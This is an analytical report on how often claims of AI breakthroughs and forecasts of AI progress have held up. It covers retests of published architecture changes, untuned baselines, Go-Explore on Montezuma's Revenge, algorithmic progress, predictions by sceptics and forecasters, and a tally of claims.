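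Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes, models of 1.2 billion parameters and 12 tests of ability. To measure luck, they trained the standard model three times from different random starts. Its average score varied by about 0.2 points. They also set a stricter threshold than usual, because if 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

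$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

Six changes passed at the usual threshold, and two of them also passed at the strict one. When the researchers moved to models of 3 billion parameters, training with one of those two broke down in all three attempts. That left Softpick, which sets weak attention links to exactly zero and had raised the smaller model's average score from 48.3% to 49.2%.

A success rate of one in 19 is probably too low. Seven changes, including Softpick, scored above the standard model at both sizes. At the larger size they led by 0.9 to 1.7 points, several times the variation measured in the smaller model. However, all seven leads are relative to a single run of the larger standard model, so if that run scored low by chance, they are all too big. The standard model had also improved since 2021, and now included SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, two of the changes that had done well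 in the earlier test.

A fix that works can also fail a retest. Hyper-connections, the parallel streams that DeepSeek later adopted, lowered the score by two points in the Tencent test, and training broke down at 3 billion parameters. Yet they had helped in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model. The test's shared software did not support one part of the design, so the test used an incomplete version.

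### Old methods that nobody had tuned

In other fields, newer methods often looked better because researchers had put little effort into the older ones. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared LSTM, a recurrent network design then 20 years old, with two newer recurrent designs. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On one standard collection of text, the newer designs had published scores of 65.4 and 62.4, compared with 69.0 for the best earlier LSTM. Melis and colleagues then used a program to search for good settings for all three designs, running about 1,500 trials for a typical model. LSTM reached 58.3, and the newer designs reached 62.2 and 59.7. LSTM also scored best on a second collection and tied with one of the newer designs on a third.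 The most likely explanation is that the inventors of the newer designs had tuned their own networks more carefully than the ones they compared them with.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 leading-conference papers on neural networks that recommend products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had chosen, often beat the networks in six of those seven. In a later, larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) could reproduce 12 of 26 papers, and simpler methods outperformed the networks in 11 of the 12. The network in the remaining paper was clearly better on only one dataset.

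In one especially embarrassing result from the first study, a neural network did worse than recommending the same most popular items to everyone. On data from a product-review site, the network put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the simpler method. The network's inventors had not included that method in their comparison.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested networks that learn to place similar pictures close together, which is useful for finding all the photographs of one species of bird. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues gave 12 newer methods and two old ones the same network and the same amount of tuning. When they combined the outputs of four trained networks, the 2006 method was the most accurate on pictures of birds, and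 its closest match was correct 68% of the time. Eight of the newer methods beat it on both cars and household products, but always by less than four percentage points.

The claims were so far off largely because most papers copied old, poor results for the 2006 method instead of running it properly. The version that seems to have produced many of those results would have used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 pictures. One widely cited paper from 2017 also ran its own method on a better network than its competitors had used. On the bird pictures, that network was about eight points more accurate than theirs before any training on the task.

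Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. They compared the two original versions with five newer ones on four collections of images, trying 100 random settings for each. They found no evidence that any version consistently beat the better of the two originals. This seems slightly too severe, since one newer version, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average on all four collections, though the difference was negligible on the easiest. But a bad method with a lot of tuning could beat a good one with little, so a paper's best result alone is very weak evidence of how good its method is.

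### Did Go-Explore solve Montezuma's Revenge?

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross many dangerous rooms and rarely earns any points. A program that presses buttons at random almost never scores, so reinforcement learning has almost no rewards to learn from. In November 2018, Stanley and Clune announced in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that a team at Uber had solved the game. By "solved" they meant that the program reliably finished the first three levels, since all later levels are nearly the same. It averaged 469,209 points, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier program, and its best games beat the human record of 1,219,200.

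Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the route it took to each. It picks one, returns to it by loading a saved game, and presses random buttons for a while. If this leads somewhere new, or to a known place by a better route, it adds the result to the archive. After many repetitions, the archive contains long, successful routes. A neural network then learns to play by imitating the best of them.

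Other researchers objected that the simulator was completely predictable, because the same button presses always had the same result. A program could find a winning sequence much as a burglar finds the combination of a safe, without learning to react to anything. Many researchers therefore use "sticky actions", in which the simulator sometimes ignores a new button press and repeats the last one, typically one time in four. The chance that 20 new presses in a row all go through is then

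$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$$

so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. Uber's final network had faced only a random delay at the start of each game.

Stanley and Clune replied that a finished player should handle randomness but need not train with it, because engineers can make almost any simulator predictable. *Go-Explore*, the paper that followed in January 2019, openly lists making the simulator predictable as part of the method. The team also trained and tested the final network with sticky actions. The network averaged 281,264 points, 40% lower but still about 25 times the earlier record.

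The program depended far more on knowledge of the game. For the highest scores, the developers had told it to track the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys. Without this help it averaged 35,410 points, 92% less, and its routes covered only the first level. With sticky actions it still averaged 33,836, about three times the earlier record.

A later version of Go-Explore could return to an earlier situation by playing instead of loading a saved game, so it could train with randomness from the start. VentureBeat's *How AI trained to beat Atari games could impact robotics* reports that it solved every previously unsolved game in a set of more than 50 and quadrupled the previous best score on *Montezuma's Revenge*. By then, its developers were raising the original objection against a rival program, which had been tested under mostly predictable conditions.

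The claim about the game therefore held up, though the program had some help. Stanley and Clune also thought the method could bring rapid progress in robotics, but Atari scores cannot confirm that.

### Where the progress came from

AI methods have improved very quickly, which is surprising if so few fixes work. By one estimate, better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible.

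They first removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer. Most had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer, with all the tested changes, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even if ten papers each correctly report a saving of 20%, a model that combines all ten improvements may save much less than the reported figures imply.

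Then they compared designs at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing. A simple formula for such an advantage is

$$G(C) = G_0\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $G_0$ is the saving at a small amount of computing $C_0$, and $\gamma$ is how fast it grows. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a change that saves a factor of 2 in a small experiment saves a factor of about 32 in a model trained with a million times as much computing. If $\gamma$ is zero, it saves a factor of 2 at any scale.

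Extrapolating to the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023, not of the very largest, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers saved a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on saved a further 3.7, and everything else they counted saved 2.6. These multiply to roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for

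$$\frac{\log(352 \times 3.7)}{\log 3360} \approx 88\%$$

of the total. A factor of 6.5 remains between this total and the estimate of 22,000. Better training data or many small innovations could explain it, and so could errors in either figure.

The extrapolation is very long, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights. It also depends on the LSTM having had good settings, and Melis and colleagues had shown how easily researchers underrate LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues followed their recommendations but acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. The two changes still account for most of the total even if the measured difference in growth rates is off by 25%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress so far has favoured large scales. That seems too strong for experiments this small, though the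 general pattern is plausible.

This pattern fits the retests, in which most changes have little effect and a few have a very large one. But it also means the retests can miss changes whose benefit grows with scale, because such changes can look useless or even harmful in a small model, and few independent researchers can afford to test them in a large one.

### A base rate for newly published fixes

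In the table, "clearly better" means a method beat the older ones consistently and by more than chance would explain. The lenient count includes any variant with a lower error in the 2021 transformer test, the seven changes that led at both sizes in the 2026 one, and methods that won on some or most of the data in the other tests.

| What researchers retested | New methods | Clearly better | Better on the lenient count |
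|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer changes, 2021 | 51 | about 5 | 15 |
| Transformer changes, 2026 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| Image matching | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Recommender systems | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent language models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | about 6 | 32 |

The figure of five comes from Zhao and colleagues, who looked back at the 2021 results. Overall, 6% to 32% of the methods survived, depending on how strictly one counts.

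Two things make these figures too low. Some of the 51 transformer variants, such as those that share weights between layers to save memory, were never meant to improve scores. Researchers also tend to organise a retest when they already suspect that a field has a problem. However, the recommender count is probably too high, because it leaves out 14 papers that nobody could reproduce, and those methods are unlikely to be better than the rest. A reasonable starting estimate is that about 15% of newly published fixes will clearly help when somebody else tries them.

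That number should change quickly once there is any independent evidence. Suppose a second group tests a fix in its own software, and that such a test succeeds for 80% of the fixes that work and 10% of those that don't. After one success, the probability that the fix works is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.1} \approx 59\%$$

and after a second independent success it is about 92%. The 80% and 10% are guesses, but with any similar figures, one or two good replications count for much more than the original paper.

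For the same reason, the 15% figure doesn't apply to claims by the heads of leading laboratories. A laboratory may have tested an idea several times, in models far larger than any university could train, before its head mentions it in public. In that case the claim is more like a fix that has already passed two replications. DeepSeek's engineers had good reason to believe in hyper-connections regardless of the results of a smaller test, because they had seen the results in a model with 27 billion parameters.

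But a laboratory also chooses which results to mention, has products to sell, and often makes a much broader claim than a paper about one change to a network. When Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether he was relying on one successful experiment or ten.

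## Were the sceptics and the forecasters more accurate?

Sceptics who say an obstacle will remain are also making a prediction, and some famous predictions of that kind were badly wrong. Believing the sceptics is therefore not necessarily safer for outsiders who can't inspect a laboratory's results.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert studied networks with a single layer of trainable weights. Their best-known result is about a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit switches on when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is greater than a threshold $b$. The four possible cases require

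$$0 \le b, \qquad w_1 > b, \qquad w_2 > b, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le b$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2b$, and $2b$ is at least $b$ because $b$ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work. They also proved results about larger pictures. For example, a network can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every dot.

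These proofs are still valid, but a second layer removes the limit. One unit can detect "at least one input is on", another can detect "both are on", and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody knew whether a network with more layers could learn its weights. They wrote that their intuition was "that the extension is sterile", and they called testing that intuition an important research problem.

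The sceptics and the forecasters were not more accurate. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used gradient descent to train networks with extra layers, which learned the two-input XOR task and others. By then many people thought Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* had proved that neural networks were a dead end, but no theorem about a single layer could prove that.

### Dreyfus and the "stopped clock"

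The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in a 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that no chess program could play even at amateur level. He was right at the time, but two years later the program Mac Hack beat him, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Dreyfus had argued that strong chess players "zero in" on the promising part of the board instead of counting through possible moves. He was right about people, but Deep Blue won without this ability, by counting through about 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero later acquired something like it by learning which moves were worth considering, and in 2017 it beat the best conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions.

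In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong credits Dreyfus with seeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he thinks Dreyfus was wrong to push his conclusions to extremes. Dreyfus wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that no direct work towards building intelligent machines was possible at the time. Dreyfus later said he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong finds that hard to reconcile with the 1965 paper.

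A reader objected that Dreyfus was a "stopped clock" from whom forecasters could learn nothing. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus's reasons had been good as well as his conclusion. The reader's objection is still relevant to how sceptics are scored. Someone who said every January from 1958 to 1997 that no computer would beat the world chess champion that year would have been right 39 times out of 40, without knowing anything about chess or computers. A sceptic's hit rate is therefore not comparable with an optimist's, and it is little help in predicting when an obstacle will be overcome.

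Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, made a mistake similar to Dreyfus's. In 1960 he gave the example "The box was in the pen," said of a boy who has found his toy box. People know that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel was right that the translation programs of his time could not use such knowledge and that sponsors expected too much of them. But he also said that no imaginable program could use it, and today's language models can.

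### A "GPT-5000" and an object on a table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an even clearer example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said he didn't think any text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, answered such questions easily.

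The interview was online by then, so GPT-4 may have been trained on the answer, but models also correctly answer variants of the question, such as ones about trays or trolleys. LeCun was probably right that few texts state the fact directly, but he overlooked that a model can infer it from thousands of sentences about spilled drinks and moving trains. His prediction about text was wrong, but he could still be right in his wider argument that a robot needs more than text to act in the physical world.

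LeCun deserves credit for giving an example that anyone could test. Many sceptics say only that machines don't "really" understand, a claim that no experiment could refute.

### Rodney Brooks marks his own work

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel. He has graded them every New Year's Day since. Most take the form "no earlier than", so they fail only if something happens before the date he gave. For example, he predicted that no American freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. Nobody built one, but that is only weak evidence that he forecasts well.

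One of his riskier predictions was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like such a service, eight years earlier than he had predicted, although people still helped the cars remotely. He had been right about the previous years, when car companies repeatedly missed their deadlines.

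Brooks also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. He later counted large language models as fulfilling this, which seems generous because they are a kind of deep learning. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that he expected progress overall to be even slower than he had thought in 2018, but progress in AI, at least, turned out to be faster.

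### What the founders promised

The best-known forecasts on the other side come from people who built the first AI programs. Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years in their 1958 paper. Simon added a broader one in 1965, and Minsky another in 1967:

| Prediction | Deadline | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | 1997, counting Deep Blue's match |
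| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts |
| A computer will write music that critics value (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | Disputed, but not by 1968 |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | It hasn't |
| Machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" (Simon) | 1985 | They can't yet |
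| The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved "within a generation" (Minsky) | About 1997 | Not by then, and people disagree about today |

The 1996 theorem is the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which a program written by William McCune proved after about 60 years of human attempts. If it counts, Simon and Newell were right that machines would succeed at both chess and mathematics, but this took 39 and 38 years, about four times the ten they predicted. In this report's terms, those two predictions are overtaken.

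Most of Minsky and Simon's colleagues seem to have been more cautious. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his figures. Only 1% said ten years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50, and 25% said more than 50. These figures add up to 62%, so they leave out over a third of the people he polled. About 70% of the reported answers were 50 years or more, which puts the date in the 2020s or later. Those answers look quite reasonable today, whereas Minsky and Simon were far off, which is partly why people quote them.

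By 2006 opinion had become much more pessimistic. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of 123 respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Asked which research approaches might contribute most, with several choices allowed, 48% of the experts chose cognitive science, the most common answer. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets, the three things that made today's systems possible. Experts can get the date roughly right and still be wrong about how it will happen, so a plausible date is weak evidence that they understand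 the obstacles.

### Experts and non-experts

Expertise seemed to matter little in the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, which were made between 1950 and 2012. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, they found a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the year they were made. If people had picked dates evenly from the next 50 years, about a fifth would have fallen in that range, so the clustering is real but moderate.

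This shows that being an expert didn't lead people to agree, but it doesn't prove that experts were no more accurate than anyone else. Two groups can have equally scattered answers while one is centred closer to the truth, and many of the predicted dates were still in the future when Armstrong and Sotala compared them.

Armstrong and colleagues think the main reason is a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts AI in 20 years may make that prediction only once or twice in a career. A RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration.

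### A 17-year difference in wording

Since 2016 Katja Grace and others have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They ask when machines without human help will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask when the same will be true of every occupation. These are the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance, from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

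| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns differ by 69 years or more in every survey, although they ought to be close because jobs consist of tasks. The questionnaire might explain part of the gap, since people in the second group first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and two other occupations, and also had to name an occupation that would be hard to automate.

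Another change of wording had a large effect. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability that machines would do every task by a certain year, and their combined answers reached 50% after 34 years. Others named the year in which the probability would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. A consistent forecaster would give the same answer to both questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that answers also varied with where respondents had gone to university. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the statistics add some uncertainty too, because analysts have to make judgement calls when they fit curves to people's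 answers and combine them.

A date such as 2047 is therefore not very meaningful. The change between surveys is more informative, because the questions stayed almost the same. The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. If researchers had understood in 2022 where language models were heading, one year's news should not have moved their forecast so far.

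In 2016, researchers also forecast when machines would be able to do particular tasks. They expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do that in late 2022. Their forecast of good translation by 2024 was about right.

In late 2024, Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed another 1,580 researchers (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The AI writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

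### Professional forecasters did worse

Other projects have asked for probabilities on questions that would be settled within a few years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50%, a level they had not expected until three years later. They also underestimated progress on a general-knowledge exam, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

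In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. One question was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the AI experts at 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, giving the superforecasters a Brier score of $(1-0.023)^2 \approx 0.95$ and the AI experts 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

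One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% probability sometimes happen. But when the institute checked the tournament in 2025, it found the same pattern on four AI questions. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. Three of the four questions were about mathematics or other written exams, so they are not independent, and anyone who underestimated language models would have missed them all. Still, expertise helped here, unlike in Armstrong and Sotala's data.

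The institute has since set up a standing panel called LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. A commenter disputed this summary of the experts' answers, and nobody can check the forecasts themselves until 2030.

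### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest recent check is by Todd, a member of that panel, who compares forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened by October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
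| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, but only slightly. By Todd's estimate, things they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

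That may be too favourable to them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records well-known public predictions. It had settled five by September, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures include Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger also counts Altman's statement that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025, which was too hedged to be proved wrong. Five predictions chosen for their fame are a poor sample. The two findings are also compatible, because a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss in the ledger but as a small error in Todd's comparison, though Musk's error was larger than that.

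*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was among the most aggressive forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 75%, 12 months of the scenario take 16 months in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario, so they were grading their own work, and the 70% to 90% range that Todd quotes comes from the same group's blog.

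All these forecasts cover the same short period, in which AI progress sped up. Hundreds of people underestimated that acceleration, but their errors were not independent and should count as one mistake. If progress slows in 2027, forecasters with the same habits could look too optimistic.

### Why early forecasts said "soon" and recent ones said "late"

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between problems that need "grind" and problems that need "insight". People can predict grind quite well because it takes a known kind of work whose pace they can measure. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which nobody could have named a date.

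Simon and Minsky needed new ideas, but they made their forecasts as though more work on existing ones would be enough. They had a few impressive programs and no trend to extrapolate. Their computers also had very little memory by modern standards. The IBM 701, which one of the Dartmouth founders designed, had 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. They could not have met their deadlines however much they worked on hand-written rules, because they lacked a method that could learn from vast amounts of data and computers that could run it.

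By the 2020s the basic method existed, and companies could improve their models by adding computing power, data and training. Forecasters now had trends to extend, but many extended them badly. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a right answer grow at a steady rate. If the odds double in each period, the score $p_t$ after $t$ periods satisfies

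$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = 2^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A model that starts at 2% scores about 4% after one period. Someone who expects two more points each period will predict 18% after eight periods, while the formula gives 84%.

Todd also says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge, but the new trend continued. Superforecasters may also have been hindered by a habit of assuming that things will stay much as they are, which usually works well in politics but badly for a technology that is improving fast. This is a guess, though it fits their large errors on AI.

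The two kinds of forecast also covered different things. Simon predicted machines that could do any work, while most of the recent questions were about tests or revenue. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about a mathematics test can still be too optimistic about when AI will replace an office manager or a plumber.

### What is left of each side's case

The optimists have been right about the direction of progress. Computers became better than people at chess, and they now prove important theorems. On written tests, even the optimists have recently been too cautious. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

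The sceptics were right about most of the early deadlines, and often about why a particular method would fail. They did worst when they went on to say "never", as Bar-Hillel and LeCun did. Predictions that the AI business would collapse have also gone badly so far. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" that was turning to AI in desperation. Its revenue grew by 22% the following year, according to danluu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

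The better sceptical arguments today are about how fast AI will change work rather than what it can do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of a job. The evidence so far supports him, as AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output. Todd and most other forecasters did not expect one by now.

Physical skill is the other area where scepticism has held up. Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, but would be by 2040. This forecast could prove wrong by being too early or too late, so it is a better test of his judgement than most of the predictions on his list.

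## How do the claims score together, and why do they go wrong?

Sceptics and optimists can each cite famous cases, so counting is fairer than comparing examples. The table lists 20 claims, all from earlier sections, that an obstacle was gone or soon would be. The last column shows how many years passed before someone achieved what the claim described. Claims that held narrowly are marked zero, but that zero applies only to the test or the mechanism.

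| Year | Claimant | Obstacle | Kind of claim | Verdict | Years until achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Dostert | Translation | Ability (forecast) | Overtaken | 43 |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | Chess championship | Benchmark (forecast) | Overtaken | 39 |
| 1965 | Simon | Any human work | Last-obstacle (forecast) | Failed | Not yet |
| 1967 | Minsky | Creating AI | Last-obstacle (forecast) | Failed | Disputed |
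| 1984 | Lenat | Learning common sense by reading | Ability (forecast) | Overtaken | About 40 |
| 1991 | Reiter | Frame problem | Mechanism | Held narrowly | 0 |
| 2012 | Brin | Self-driving cars for the public | Ability (forecast) | Overtaken | 8 |
| 2015 | He and colleagues | Vanishing gradients | Mechanism | Held | 0 |
| 2015 | Ioffe and Szegedy | Shifting inputs inside networks | Mechanism | Failed | Not yet |
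| 2016 | Microsoft | Transcribing telephone calls | Benchmark | Overtaken | Under 1 |
| 2016 | Musk | Driving | Ability (forecast) | Failed | Not yet |
| 2017 | Kirkpatrick and colleagues | Catastrophic forgetting | Mechanism | Held narrowly | 0 |
| 2018 | Microsoft | Translating Chinese news | Benchmark | Held narrowly | 0 |
| 2018 | Stanley and Clune | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Benchmark | Held | 0 |
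| 2019 | Language-model researchers | Winograd schemas | Benchmark | Held narrowly | 0 |
| 2020 | Moult | Protein structure | Ability | Held | 0 |
| 2023 | Suleyman | Hallucination | Ability (forecast) | Failed | Not yet |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Complex reasoning | Ability | Held narrowly | 0 |
| 2025 | Altman | AGI | Last-obstacle | Open | – |
| 2025 | Douglas | Continual learning | Ability (forecast) | Open | – |

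These are the verdicts by kind of claim:

| Kind | Held | Held narrowly | Overtaken | Failed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Last-obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Of the 18 claims, excluding the two still open, 3 held fully (17%) and 8 held at least narrowly (44%). Adding the overtaken claims brings the total to 13 (72%).

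With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval around the 44% runs from 22% to 69%. The selection adds more uncertainty. Suppose a false claim is $s$ times as likely as a true one to end up in such a table. If $t$ is the hit rate in the table and $h$ the hit rate among all claims, then

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = s\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If people remember failures three times as well as successes, the upper end of the interval rises from 69% to 87%. If they remember successes twice as well as failures, the lower end falls from 22% to 12%. A range of 12% to 87% is too wide to justify quoting 44% as AI researchers' hit rate.

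### Do broader claims fail more often?

Narrow claims appear to have held up better than broad ones. At least narrowly, 3 of 4 mechanism claims and 3 of 5 benchmark claims held, compared with 2 of 7 ability claims and 0 of 2 last-obstacle claims. If narrow and broad claims were equally reliable, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in 13. The result also depends on how claims are classified, which is a matter of judgement. Moult's claim could count as a benchmark claim because it rested on a contest, and Suleyman's as a mechanism claim because hallucination is a technical failure.

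Most of the broad claims were also forecasts, and whether a claim was a forecast seems to matter more than how broad it was. None of the eight forecasts with a verdict came true on time, while eight of the ten announcements about the present held at least narrowly. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. Broader announcements did not fail more often than narrower ones: 3 of 4 mechanism claims held, as did 3 of 4 benchmark claims and 2 of 2 ability claims.

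People quote forecasts mostly when they miss, so the true difference is probably smaller. The AI researchers who in 2016 expected good machine translation by 2024 were about right, but they aren't in the table. There is also a logical reason to trust broad claims less, since a claim about a system can't be more likely to be true than a narrower claim it implies. The table has too few broad announcements to show how much less likely broad claims are to be true.

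### The first step

One mistake behind the missed dates is what the translation researcher Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy. People see a computer do something badly that no computer could do before, and conclude that doing it well is only a matter of time. He thought getting from nothing to a bad performance is usually much easier than getting from a bad performance to a good one. Dostert made this mistake about translation, and Brin and Musk made it about driving.

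Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes how, in October 1967, Bar-Hillel was about to tell a conference that six or seven good opening moves don't show that a computer can play chess. The day before, Papert had announced that a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT already played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted his error, then went to MIT to play against the program. It answered his first moves within about a second, with standard opening moves. On the tenth move he chose one that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and made such a bad mistake that he was clearly going to win.

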